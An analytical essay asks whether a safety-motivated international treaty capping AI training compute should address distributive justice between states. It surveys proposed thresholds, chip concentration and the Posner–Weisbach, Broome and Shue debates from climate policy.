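# Whether distributive justice should shape a safety-motivated AI compute treaty

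## What a compute cap is and what it would divide

A compute cap is an internationally agreed limit on the computing power that developers may use for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. Advocates want a cap for safety because they fear that companies will soon build systems nobody can control. They doubt that any company or government will hold back while its rivals continue, so they propose a treaty under which the key states all accept the same limit and check one another's compliance.

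Computing power is also a valuable resource, and few countries have much of it. A treaty that limits it therefore raises a question of distributive justice, which concerns who should get what, and on what grounds. Climate negotiators have argued over the same question for decades. Some people think an agreement against a common danger should address only that danger, because states will refuse to sign anything that also requires them to redistribute wealth or power. Others think disadvantaged states have no obligation to honour an agreement that freezes existing inequality, and will sooner or later stop honouring it. Whether these arguments apply to AI depends largely on what a compute cap would divide.

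### Why the proposals aim at compute

Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI models, and it comes from specialised chips. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model does its task well, and the total FLOP used measures the size of the training run. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, gives the speed of an H100, the Nvidia chip that most estimates use as their yardstick, as about 990 trillion FLOP/s. At half that speed, a thousand H100s take about 23 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen take four years.

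Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer training compute as the main trigger for limits on AI models. They admit that it is an indirect proxy for risk, but it has driven much of the progress in AI, and inspectors can quantify it before a run begins. They reject tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger because a test cannot find a failure that nobody has thought of.

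The other attraction of capping compute is that it depends on physical chips, which few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, concludes that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre, or in the worst case halt production. Control of the supply seems harder than Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* suggests, which calls it "easy" because all the relevant companies and factories are in the United States, China or states that depend on them. American export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips to China, yet *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection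 of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the number smuggled there through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Large facilities are also hard to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling plant is too big for an ordinary building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chiller as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest sites, including those still under construction in July 2026, have capacity equal to only about 27% of deployed AI compute.

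A cap is easiest to check when it applies only to very large training runs, but it will have to fall as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adopts an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² within three years to hold capabilities where they were. Scher and colleagues would slow the decline by also restricting research on algorithms. Without such restrictions, the limit would come to cover ever smaller developers, including those in countries that were never near the frontier.

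Anyone can copy an algorithm without taking it from its owner, but a chip sits in one place, and an hour of its time spent on one user's work is lost to everyone else. These properties make compute controllable. They also make it something to be shared out, a connection with justice that advocates of a cap do not always draw. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), an early survey of the field, lists redistributing AI development across countries among the possible uses of compute policy, alongside changing the pace of progress.

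### The proposed thresholds

In an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a moratorium above one level of training compute and regulation above a lower one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agreement in November 2025 that also has two levels, one prohibited and one monitored. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if it is built with present methods. Koopmanschap and Barten found thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared: the MIRI agreement, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and others, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

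| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP per training run) | Regulated, licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| MIRI agreement, 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴; 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵, as an initial ceiling | none given |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

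The strictest and loosest prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand, and the limit chosen determines who is affected. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s nearly eight months at half speed, so a ban at that level would affect only the richest developers. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would affect many more. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Their proposed agreement would also require owners to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, in a monitored facility.

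As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. Neither the September 2026 call for a slowdown nor talks between the United States and China have produced one.

### An equal ceiling and a divided total

Every threshold in the table is a per-run ceiling, a limit on the size of any single training run that is the same for everyone. A treaty could instead cap a total, such as the number of AI chips in the world or the number that factories may add each year, and give each state a quota of that total.

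The best-known cap on total compute is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the terms quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong review of the scenario, member countries limit growth in their total production of robots and compute to a factor of four a year, and the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Two papers consider similar instruments for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in FLOP allowances among companies to make AI more efficient, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued compute permits in a survey of ways to reduce inequality.

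A per-run ceiling raises a problem of distribution, as quotas do. In a hypothetical case, State A holds 800,000 AI chips and has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. State B holds 100,000 chips, has four times as many people, and has trained models with at most 10²⁴ FLOP. They agree on a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per run. Neither may now train anything larger, so the rule treats them alike. But A keeps a model with a hundred times the training compute of anything B may lawfully build, and has eight times as many chips to run it on. A also gives up its next model, which B could not have matched.

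Suppose A and B instead cap their combined total at the present 900,000 chips. Dividing the total by current holdings gives A 800,000 and B 100,000, while dividing it by population gives A 180,000 and B 720,000. Switching from the first formula to the second would therefore shift 620,000 chips from A to B. Both formulas provide the same safety if the danger depends on the total number of chips and not on who holds them.

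A compute cap's effect on existing leads depends on whether it covers models that already exist. Under the MIRI agreement, owners keep their chips and can go on using their existing models. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore stay in service, although no newcomer could lawfully train its equal. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of America's technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks, because the leader can no longer pull away. Miotti's treaty sets the same threshold of 10²⁴ but obliges states to prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above it as well as their development. On that wording, the leaders would have to give up their existing models above that threshold.

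The ceiling proposals also involve a total to divide. Koopmanschap and Barten record caps on chip production in both the MIRI agreement and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and somebody has to decide who gets the limited output. The draft by If Anyone Builds It also gives states unequal authority over who may exceed a nominally equal ceiling. A 15-member council can authorise runs above the ceiling by a two-thirds vote, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold a third of the seats. States outside the treaty may not own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

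Quotas only make the bargaining more visible. The LessWrong review expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of Plan A to negotiate, because its author sees no natural point of agreement. Equal shares per person would cut into China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to shares based on what each country already has. These interests are reversed for compute, where shares based on existing holdings favor the United States and equal shares per person favor China.

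### How compute is spread today

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The concentration is growing, and the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18% of the world's total, but it relies on less powerful chips.

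The Chinese figure is uncertain. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, smuggled compute makes up roughly a third of all the compute in China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Earlier estimates of China's share were higher. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave China 15% of the world's cluster performance in May 2025, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave it 15% of compute capacity, with 75% for the United States and 5% for the European Union. Because the methods differ, the drop from 15% to 10% is weak evidence that China's share has fallen.

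These shares describe where chips are, and a treaty would have to specify whether to count chips by location, ownership or use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. If an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a French developer, three states are connected to the same chips, and a quota system must count them towards one state's quota.

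A quota based on holdings would also depend on the date used to measure them. The United States has a larger share of new compute than of existing compute, so each year of delay would raise its baseline. That baseline is partly a result of US export controls, which affect where chips go, and a government that regards the controls as illegitimate is unlikely to accept their results as a neutral starting point.

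The strongest AI powers, meaning the states that must take part for a cap to limit frontier AI, are therefore the United States and China. But other countries also matter to safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. Under a lasting treaty, states with almost no compute today would have to agree never to acquire much.

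### Three questions about justice

People who argue about fairness in a compute treaty tend to conflate three questions. The first is what division of compute would be just, such as equal shares per head, shares according to need, or shares that respect what people have already built. The second is whether justice should influence the treaty at all. The third is whether it should do so inside the text, through quotas, exemptions and seats on the council, or through separate arrangements that give poorer states money or access to AI while the cap does not specify shares.

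Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who is certain that equal shares per head are just may still want to keep them out of the treaty because the United States would refuse to take part. Someone with no theory of just shares may still want to remove the worst inequities, because the states that suffer them would otherwise leave. And a person who thinks that rich countries owe poor ones a great deal may prefer to address that debt outside an arms-control agreement.

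The dispute is over whether justice should shape a safety treaty and, if so, which parts of it. Neither question requires agreement on the right formula for national quotas, although negotiators who chose to cap total compute would need one.

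## The case for keeping redistribution out of the treaty

In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the University of Chicago law professors Posner and Weisbach made an influential case for keeping redistribution out of a climate treaty. They support both a climate agreement and efforts towards economic justice, but argue that combining the two would leave poor countries far worse off. They would also keep compensation for past emissions out of the treaty. *Climate Justice*, Farber's (2012) review of the book, quotes them as favouring far more redistribution from rich people in rich nations to poor people in poor ones than anyone was seriously proposing.

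Their argument starts from the fact that joining a treaty is voluntary. Each government judges the national interest for itself, and it will refuse a draft that it thinks would leave the country worse off than having no treaty. A small country's refusal may do little damage, but a treaty will do little for the climate if the largest emitters reject it. The book calls it "a cruel irony" that demands for justice could drive a large emitter away and leave the poor, who most need protection from warming, with neither that protection nor the redistribution.

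The claim about who needs protection rests on estimates such as those in *Global Warming and Social Justice* (Posner and Sunstein 2008), an article that led up to the book. At 2.5°C of warming, India would lose about 4.9% of its GDP, Africa 3.9%, the United States 0.45% and China 0.22%, while Russia would gain. The United States and China together produced nearly 40% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2004. In Posner and Sunstein's example, a worldwide carbon tax of $70 a ton might be best for the world, but the United States would do better with $30, or even $10. A climate treaty therefore depends on the countries that gain least from it, and those countries can demand payment for joining.

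A treaty may include side payments, meaning money, technology or access that a state receives for joining or staying. In a 2016 review of Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach's *Climate Change Justice*, Kelleher quotes the book's claim that a treaty could well require side payments to the United States from very poor and vulnerable countries such as Bangladesh. Bernstein (2016), in *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, adds that Posner and Weisbach would favour such payments if nothing else would bring the rich countries in. They therefore go beyond neutrality about distribution and would accept a treaty that moves money from poor to rich, because they think the poor would still be better off than with no treaty.

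### A test of feasibility

Posner and Weisbach defend the principle behind this argument in *International Paretianism* (2013). International Paretianism requires that a treaty make at least one state better off and leave no member worse off in its own judgment. Economists call this kind of condition a participation constraint. A state joins only if it expects to do at least as well as under its outside option, which is what it expects to get without a treaty.

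Posner and Weisbach illustrate the constraint with income tax. Suppose a government asks people to declare their income and pay tax on it, but never audits anyone or punishes a false return. The policy would be excellent if people complied, but they have no reason to. A policy that gives them a reason is better, even though voluntary payment would work better if everyone were honest. Posner and Weisbach likewise want treaty designers to work out which treaties states would sign and then choose the best of those.

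Posner and Weisbach say International Paretianism is only a feasibility constraint, in reply to several critics who attacked it as a moral principle. The ordinary Pareto principle does have moral content, since a change that helps some people and harms nobody is an improvement. International Paretianism lacks this content because a state can gain from a treaty while many of its citizens lose. A government that cares about only a few of its people may sign a treaty that is terrible for the rest, and that treaty would still satisfy International Paretianism. Posner and Weisbach also deny that the constraint treats the present distribution as legitimate. They say it assumes only that this distribution will continue until states agree to change it.

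The difficulty with International Paretianism is deciding what counts as a state's interest. Posner and Weisbach mean perceived interest, which they allow can include ethical concerns. But if a government's interest is whatever it happens to care about, every treaty that states have freely signed passes the test. They avoid this result by making the historical claim that states define their interests narrowly, mainly in terms of wealth and security. Without that claim, International Paretianism would be close to a truism.

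### The evidence from existing treaties

Most treaties deal with routine matters such as extradition, taxation and embassies, and governments sign them to exchange particular benefits. Posner and Weisbach think the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, almost certainly fits this pattern too. Human rights treaties are less of a counterexample than they appear, even though governments that sign them accept limits on how they treat their own people. Liberal democracies mostly had nothing to change, and where they did, they entered reservations that excused them. Authoritarian governments signed because they were bribed or threatened, then mostly ignored the treaties. Only countries in transition seem to have changed their behaviour, and their new liberal governments joined to lock in liberal rights.

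The design of international institutions supports the same view. States keep vetoes, exempt themselves from a court's jurisdiction, or leave when they like, and almost no institution can enforce its decisions against a state that resists. Posner and Weisbach conclude that anyone who proposes a treaty to redistribute wealth or right past wrongs has to explain why states would behave so differently.

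Posner and Weisbach also argue that some climate advocates are inconsistent. These advocates want every person to have an equal right to emit, on the ground that common resources belong equally to everyone, but they do not propose equal shares of the natural resources inside states' borders. Posner and Weisbach think the same argument would apply to those resources. They suspect that the advocates know states would refuse, and so already limit their proposals to what is feasible without defending where they draw the limit.

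This record is good evidence that states rarely accept a treaty that leaves them worse off. It is weaker evidence against redistribution, because a treaty that brings a large gain can give most of it to poor members without leaving any member worse off. Including threats also stretches the principle, because a government that signs to escape a threat may be worse off than it was before the threat was made, even if it is better off than if the threat had been carried out. Posner and Weisbach describe how states usually behave, and they mention a possible exception, the Western rejection of the international slave trade in the nineteenth century, which they say was ethical or at least appeared to be.

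### Helping the poor by other means

Posner and Weisbach give a further reason for separating aid from the treaty, which would apply even if rich states were generous. They define the "altruism fund" as the value of everything wealthy states will give poor states purely to help the people there, and they suppose that it is a fixed share of national income. Generosity inside the treaty then reduces generosity elsewhere. If a rich country will give $10 billion a year and its treaty concessions cost $6 billion, it has $4 billion left for all other aid, such as vaccines and schools.

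On that assumption, poor countries do better under a treaty that cuts emissions wherever cutting is cheapest. They benefit from a safer climate, and the money saved remains available for aid. A treaty that exempts poor countries to help them would cut emissions inefficiently. Posner and Weisbach think that allocating the burden by ethical rather than economic criteria would vastly raise the cost of stabilising the atmosphere. Negotiated money transfers would avoid that waste, but they would be hard to revise as conditions changed.

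Posner and Sunstein object that emissions cuts are a benefit in kind rather than cash, like a housing grant for people who might prefer to spend the money on food or health care. India, for example, might rather have cash for education or AIDS prevention. The cuts would also help poor people in the future, who will probably be richer than poor people today, and some of the benefit would go to wealthy people in poor countries. Posner and Sunstein say that anyone who defends this crude form of redistribution must explain why it is feasible when a less crude form is not.

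That challenge may have an answer, because a legislature that would never vote for a large cash transfer might accept favourable terms for poor countries as part of an agreement that protects its own voters. The treaty would then increase the fund. Posner and Weisbach only suppose that the fund is fixed, and Farber points out that they offer no evidence that help given through a treaty crowds out other help.

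### What the surplus leaves open

A treaty that prevents great damage creates value that its members can share. Let vᵢ be what the treaty is worth to state i before any side payments, and oᵢ the value of its outside option. The treaty surplus is the members' total gain over their outside options, or the sum of vᵢ − oᵢ. State i joins if vᵢ + pᵢ is at least oᵢ, where pᵢ is the side payment it receives (negative if it pays). Since the payments add up to zero, some set of payments will satisfy every member if the surplus is positive, leaving aside the cost of arranging them.

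Many different sets of payments may leave every state better off, and Posner and Weisbach concede that International Paretianism "has nothing to say about how this surplus should be distributed". A treaty that gave poor countries nearly all of the surplus would satisfy the principle, but it excludes demands that add up to more than the surplus.

In their example, the Indian public sincerely believes that justice entitles India to wealth from the rich countries, and will not let its government sign a treaty that doesn't provide it. If India demands a large part of the surplus, the treaty can go ahead, but only if the United States and the other countries pay. If India demands more than the whole surplus, the United States might face a cost of $150 billion for $50 billion in climate benefits. It will refuse that net loss of $100 billion, just as it would refuse to give the same sum away for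 nothing.

Posner and Weisbach therefore think moral argument can itself wreck a treaty. The treaty's surplus is finite, but the amount people may think they are owed for a moral wrong has no obvious limit. If advocates persuade Indians, Chinese and Brazilians that each of their countries deserves 40% of the gain, the demands come to 120% before any other country makes a claim. This seems right, but it applies to rich countries as well as poor ones. A rich country's belief that it has earned its lead and may keep all of it is also a moral claim about distribution, and demands based on that belief can use up the surplus just as quickly.

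Posner and Weisbach raise a deeper objection to their own view. A self-interested state will want as much of the surplus as it can get, not just slightly more than what it would have without a treaty. In that case bargaining power determines how the surplus is divided, and ethics has no role even in that division. They call the objection coherent but say they do not know whether it is correct. Perhaps voters would punish a leader for signing a treaty that makes the country worse off, but not for accepting less than the largest possible gain. Leaders might then have some freedom to do what is right for the world. If they have none, a treaty on the strong states' terms would still be better than no treaty.

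Posner and Weisbach leave that question open, though how far justice can enter a feasible treaty depends on the answer. Their advice to drop the subject also assumes that moral arguments can persuade poor countries to refuse a treaty that would benefit them, but can't persuade rich countries to accept a smaller share of the gain. This may be true, since people are probably easier to convince of what others owe them than of what they owe. But it is a claim about public opinion, which their survey of treaties does not test.

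### Compensating those who must change

The philosopher John Broome reached a similar conclusion from elementary economics, though he still insists that emitters act unjustly. Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, begins with the fact that emitters of greenhouse gas do not bear most of the harm they cause, which makes that harm an externality. Apart from rare exceptions, when there is an externality, some change would benefit some people without making anyone worse off. If so, nobody needs to make a sacrifice to deal with climate change, although governments have negotiated for decades on the assumption that somebody must.

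In *Do not ask for morality*, a 2015 talk, Broome uses two islands to explain how people alive today could protect the climate without consuming less. Factories on Windward Island send smog across to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders could pay for cleaner air, and both islands would gain. Future generations cannot pay the present, so Broome supposes that the wind stops anything from travelling back to Windward Island, but that the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind. They can then cut their smog and repay themselves by keeping some of the gifts. People alive today likewise leave roads, cities and other capital to their successors. They can put some of that investment into clean energy and keep their own consumption constant. Their successors inherit less capital but a better climate, and end up better off.

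In his 2012 lecture, Broome compares three courses. Under business as usual, nothing changes. Under Compensation, the present generation cuts emissions and fully compensates itself for doing so. Under Optimum, it cuts emissions and bears some of the cost, because that does the most good overall. Broome thinks Optimum is best, but the repeated failure of climate negotiations has made him "cynical" about reaching it. He now recommends aiming for Compensation, which he elsewhere calls efficiency without sacrifice. Negotiators would then discuss how to share a benefit rather than a burden, which he hopes will go more smoothly.

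Carrying this out takes a great deal of borrowing, because a carbon price would hurt present consumers and producers, and its revenue would not be enough to compensate them all. Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, propose a new international institution that would issue very long-term bonds to finance the rest. They acknowledge that the purpose of the compensation is to buy off opposition, and that the recipients have no right to it.

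Broome clearly recognises the injustice. If you keep your neighbour awake with noise and then accept money to stop, you both gain, but you have profited from wronging her. He would accept this injustice to get an agreement and correct it as far as possible. Broome and Foley want most of the benefit to go to the poor and to those who have emitted little. Broome also suggests that later governments could cancel the debt, which would move the world from Compensation towards Optimum, so he postpones justice rather than giving it up. Posner and Weisbach, by contrast, doubt that anything is owed for past emissions.

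Budolfson's *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change* (2021) shows that this difference matters in practice. In a standard economic model, until nearly 2100 the best carbon tax leaves every region with lower output than it would have under no policy. If the tax makes both Bangladesh and the United States poorer in our lifetimes, a transfer from Bangladesh to the United States cannot leave both better off in that time. Borrowing against future gains might solve the problem, but then each rich country could compensate its citizens at the expense of their descendants, who will be richer, and would not need Bangladesh's money. Broome's proposal thus avoids the worst implication of Posner and Weisbach's, which is that poor countries would pay rich ones, but it depends on a bank that can support more long-term borrowing than most governments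 could alone.

Broome's reason for treating inequality separately from climate change depends on what caused the inequality. Broome and Foley trace today's inequality mainly to colonial exploitation and two centuries of unequal development. Climate change has added to it only recently. They allow that there might be a case for tackling both problems together if climate change were the main cause.

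### Extending the argument to a compute cap

Posner, Weisbach, Sunstein and Broome were writing about climate. The argument that follows extends their reasoning to AI and adds premises they have not endorsed.

The most important new premise is that failure could harm rich and poor alike, whereas in the climate case the poor have most to lose. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects, a farmer in Malawi who will never use a data centre has as much at stake in the cap as an engineer in California. A larger national quota is worth nothing to people who do not survive to use it. Posner and Sunstein concede, as a caveat to their own argument, that emissions cuts become a much better way to help the poor if the risk of catastrophe is not low and falls mostly on people in desperate conditions. Applied to AI, this caveat implies that the cap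 itself is the main benefit rich states can give poor ones, so advocates of redistribution who delay it would be risking the larger benefit for the smaller.

This depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. A government that thinks the danger is remote will see a cap that leaves others with hundreds of times its compute mainly as a way to keep it behind.

Urgency strengthens the case in a way that has no close parallel in climate policy. A climate treaty that arrives five years late can still prevent much of the damage, but no treaty can undo the release of a system that nobody can control. Delay also makes a compute cap harder to operate, because the ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the ceiling would have to be a ninth as high after two years of arguing over national shares, and each country newly affected by the lower ceiling would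 have something new to bargain over. Urgency counts against redistribution only if negotiators could agree faster without it.

Very few states are indispensable to a compute treaty, which should make the bargaining simpler. The United States and China have a far larger share of AI compute than they had of emissions in 2004. If they agree, a cap can begin to limit frontier AI before other states sign. A treaty that also tried to settle the claims of 190 other countries would divide the same surplus among many more claimants. But because both powers are indispensable, either can block the whole treaty. Budolfson warns that a state in climate negotiations might refuse even a favourable offer to extract a larger one, and a state that knows the treaty cannot work without it has a strong incentive to do the same.

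For compute, however, China is both indispensable and disadvantaged by any division based on present holdings. If China cited fairness and refused to sign without a larger share or an end to export controls, the United States would have to treat the demand as a condition of agreement. It would face the same situation as it does with India in Posner and Weisbach's example, and International Paretianism would allow the concession. The principle gives less weight to a claim from Nigeria or Indonesia, because the cap could start without them. In practice, then, the argument excludes the claims of states with little bargaining power, regardless of merit.

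A defender of the argument can accept this and still hold that those states are better off with the cap than without it. The defender should then prefer a per-run ceiling to national quotas, because a ceiling doesn't require deciding each country's share. Letting owners keep their chips and existing models would also compensate, in roughly Broome's sense, those who have to stop. This costs no new money and leaves the strongest powers with something they value. But it has the flaw Broome admits in his own proposal, since the developers who created the danger would keep the advantage they gained by creating it.

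Posner and Weisbach's point about consistency is stronger for chips than for emissions. Nobody owned the atmosphere when climate negotiators began to divide it, but every AI chip has an owner who paid for it and sits within some government's jurisdiction. Asking the United States to give up chips is therefore more like asking it to give up oilfields than asking it to cut emissions. The comparison fits future chips less well, because a cap on growth would divide permission to make new chips, and nobody has a settled claim to that permission.

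The objection to in-kind aid also applies to compute quotas. Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and a country that cannot reliably power its hospitals might prefer almost any other form of aid. If it could sell its quota, the question would again be why rich states would grant a valuable permit but not the cash.

The argument that redistribution would endanger a fragile treaty weakens as Washington and Beijing become more alarmed about an unlimited race. The more dangerous they think the race is, the worse their alternatives to a treaty look and the more they gain by signing one. Two governments that expected the race to kill their own citizens should accept almost any division of compute to stop it, and moderate redistribution would not drive them away. If they see only a modest danger, they have little to gain from a treaty, and even a minor transfer could stop them from signing.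 Someone who opposes redistribution because the treaty is fragile therefore has to assume that the governments are less afraid than the people who designed the cap. That position is coherent, because states decide whether to join based on how they perceive their own interests.

The argument also leaves out how powerful states can change the choices of weaker ones. Posner, in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, compares a state's position under the treaty with a world in which no treaty exists. Budolfson objects that states can alter one another's interests through threats, tariffs and sanctions, and so can make it worthwhile for a state to comply with a treaty that would otherwise be against its interests. The draft by If Anyone Builds It would do something similar by restricting chips in states outside the treaty. Once the strongest powers have adopted such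 a rule, a weaker state can no longer choose a world without a treaty, only whether to join or to stay outside and face the restrictions anyway. It may well join a treaty that leaves it worse off than no treaty would have. International Paretianism forbids such a treaty, but the strongest powers could still bring it about, because the participation constraint protects a state only if its refusal would matter.

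Broome's reason for postponing justice is harder to extend to AI caps. Caps did not cause the present gap in compute, just as climate change did not cause most of the world's inequality, but a lasting cap would make the gap permanent. A defender can reply that the gap would widen faster without a treaty, and the rising American share of new compute supports this. However, Broome's proposal leaves later governments free to cancel a debt, and a permanent ceiling would give the states it holds back no comparable remedy. A cap that followed his reasoning would need an expiry date, or a fixed time at which its members had to reconsider who may hold what.

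## The case for building justice into the treaty

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *The Unavoidability of Justice* (1992) that negotiators cannot set justice aside, nearly two decades before Posner and Weisbach wrote as if advocates had introduced it and could agree to leave it out. A state will refuse a bargain it thinks unfair, so a negotiator who ignores fairness risks coming back without a treaty.

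### When a state can refuse

Shue's argument applies only where one state needs another's consent. Shue explains in *Global environment and international inequality* that rich states have long dealt with poor ones on unequal terms, which was easy because they rarely needed poor states' voluntary cooperation, until environmental damage made it necessary. In *After You*, Shue (1994) argues that global emissions had to stop growing, yet emissions from poor countries had to rise if their people were to escape poverty, so rich countries had to cut theirs by at least as much. Rich countries also had to ask poor ones to accept emissions per person far below what rich countries had reached, and below what poor countries could have sustained for some time with their own resources. Shue thought that no people in recorded history had chosen such a limit.

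A compute cap would place much the same demand on states that have never trained a frontier model. They would promise to stay below a level that others have reached and that they might one day reach themselves. They would probably lose less than the poor countries Shue discusses, because a country can use a foreign model without training its own, though only as long as the model's owner allows it.

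Posner and Weisbach give Shue the same answer they give about India, which is that demands larger than the treaty surplus prevent a treaty, while smaller ones are compatible with International Paretianism. Suppose a treaty between A and B would produce a surplus of 100. A's public will not accept a share below 50, and B's will not accept one below 30. Several divisions would satisfy both, such as 60 for A and 40 for B.

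This reply is correct, but anyone who makes it accepts much of Shue's argument. When the minimums are 50 and 30, a negotiator who ignores fairness and offers B a share of 10 will lose a treaty worth 100, even though B would have gained money and security from it. Posner and Weisbach can say that B's refusal shows that 10 does not make B better off by its own judgment. But then negotiators have to find out what B considers fair before they can apply the principle.

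Bernstein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice*, goes further than Shue, arguing that a just treaty would pass Posner and Weisbach's test better than the treaty they favour. Many people reject the idea that the right policy is whichever produces the most welfare, and they think of their country's interests in other terms, religious or secular. They have little reason to accept a proposal that only a welfare calculation can justify. Bernstein therefore wants negotiators to offer only terms that they can justify to one another under a shared conception of justice, and she takes that conception from John Rawls's principles for relations between states.

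States would probably not find such a conception. In the climate negotiations, the United States had its own minimum terms. Bernstein herself quotes Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, who said in 2014 that basing a new agreement on the 1992 division between developed and developing countries would be "a deal-breaker", because developed countries did not accept the view of the world behind it.

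For most countries, Shue's argument is weaker when applied to compute than to emissions. A government that refuses a climate treaty can go on burning coal, which many countries can mine themselves. A government that refuses a compute treaty still needs chips, which the strongest AI powers can withhold if they act together. Those powers would then seldom have to ask other countries for anything, the position Shue says rich states were used to. China is the obvious exception, since it makes some of its own chips and a cap could not work without it. Other countries gain bargaining power as algorithms improve and smaller clusters become dangerous, because inspectors will need access to more places.

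### Paying people to stop

*After You* also makes a moral argument that does not depend on anyone's power to refuse. Most people think it much worse to go on wrongfully harming others than to decline to help them. Shue argues that a rich country that keeps emitting as before is harming others, because the atmosphere can absorb only so much, and any country that takes more than its fair share takes it from somebody else and makes them unfairly worse off. He concludes that such a country should cut its excess emissions at its own expense, whether or not there is a treaty. Shue calls it "simple bullying" to threaten to go on doing wrong unless others agree to one's terms, so the country may not offer the cut as a concession in return for something else.

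Shue rejects the objection that nobody can exceed a fair share before states have agreed what the shares are. He argues that people constantly judge agreements to be fair or unfair, so they must have standards that do not come from agreements. He admits that the exact boundary of a fair share is hard to find, but argues that some cases are so far past it that its exact position doesn't matter. He cites figures showing that industrialised countries emitted 11.9 tons of carbon dioxide per person a year, compared with 1.1 tons in developing countries.

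In *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), a book he wrote with Weisbach, Stephen Gardiner makes the related charge that paying polluters to stop resembles extortion. The charge concerns the baseline Posner and Weisbach use. They measure each state's gain against the status quo, which takes as given both what states have and what states will do if nobody pays them to stop polluting.

Whether a deal counts as a gain or a loss can depend on the baseline. Suppose B's welfare is 100 if A does nothing dangerous and 60 if A carries on. Stopping would cost A 5, but A demands 30. If B pays, it ends up with 70, which is 10 more than it would have had without the deal but 30 less than if A had never endangered it. International Paretianism relies on the first comparison, so it would allow any payment between 5 and 40. A could raise the upper limit by becoming more dangerous. If A could reduce B's welfare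 without a deal from 60 to 40, it could charge up to 60.

According to Farber, Posner and Weisbach suggest that the Bush administration may have had a secret plan to raise American emissions to win concessions in a later treaty. Farber calls this fanciful and notes that they offer no evidence. A government that expected a compute cap based on present holdings would hardly need a secret plan, because it would have an ordinary commercial reason to buy chips early.

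Gardiner's charge seems to fit AI companies well. A company that may be about to build something that kills everyone, or a government that backs it, has no more right to payment for stopping than a company that has been testing explosives in a residential street. The charge is weaker between the United States and China. If each is endangering the other, each can stop on condition that the other does too, and neither is demanding payment from an innocent party.

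Countries that have created none of the danger are in a different position. If Kenya promised never to train a model above the ceiling, that would not be a ransom, since a Kenyan project above the ceiling would endanger other people too. The deal looks more like a ransom if Kenya must also accept that the leading states keep their most advanced models and have the decisive vote on who may exceed the ceiling. Kenya would then be making concessions in return for safety it was entitled to anyway.

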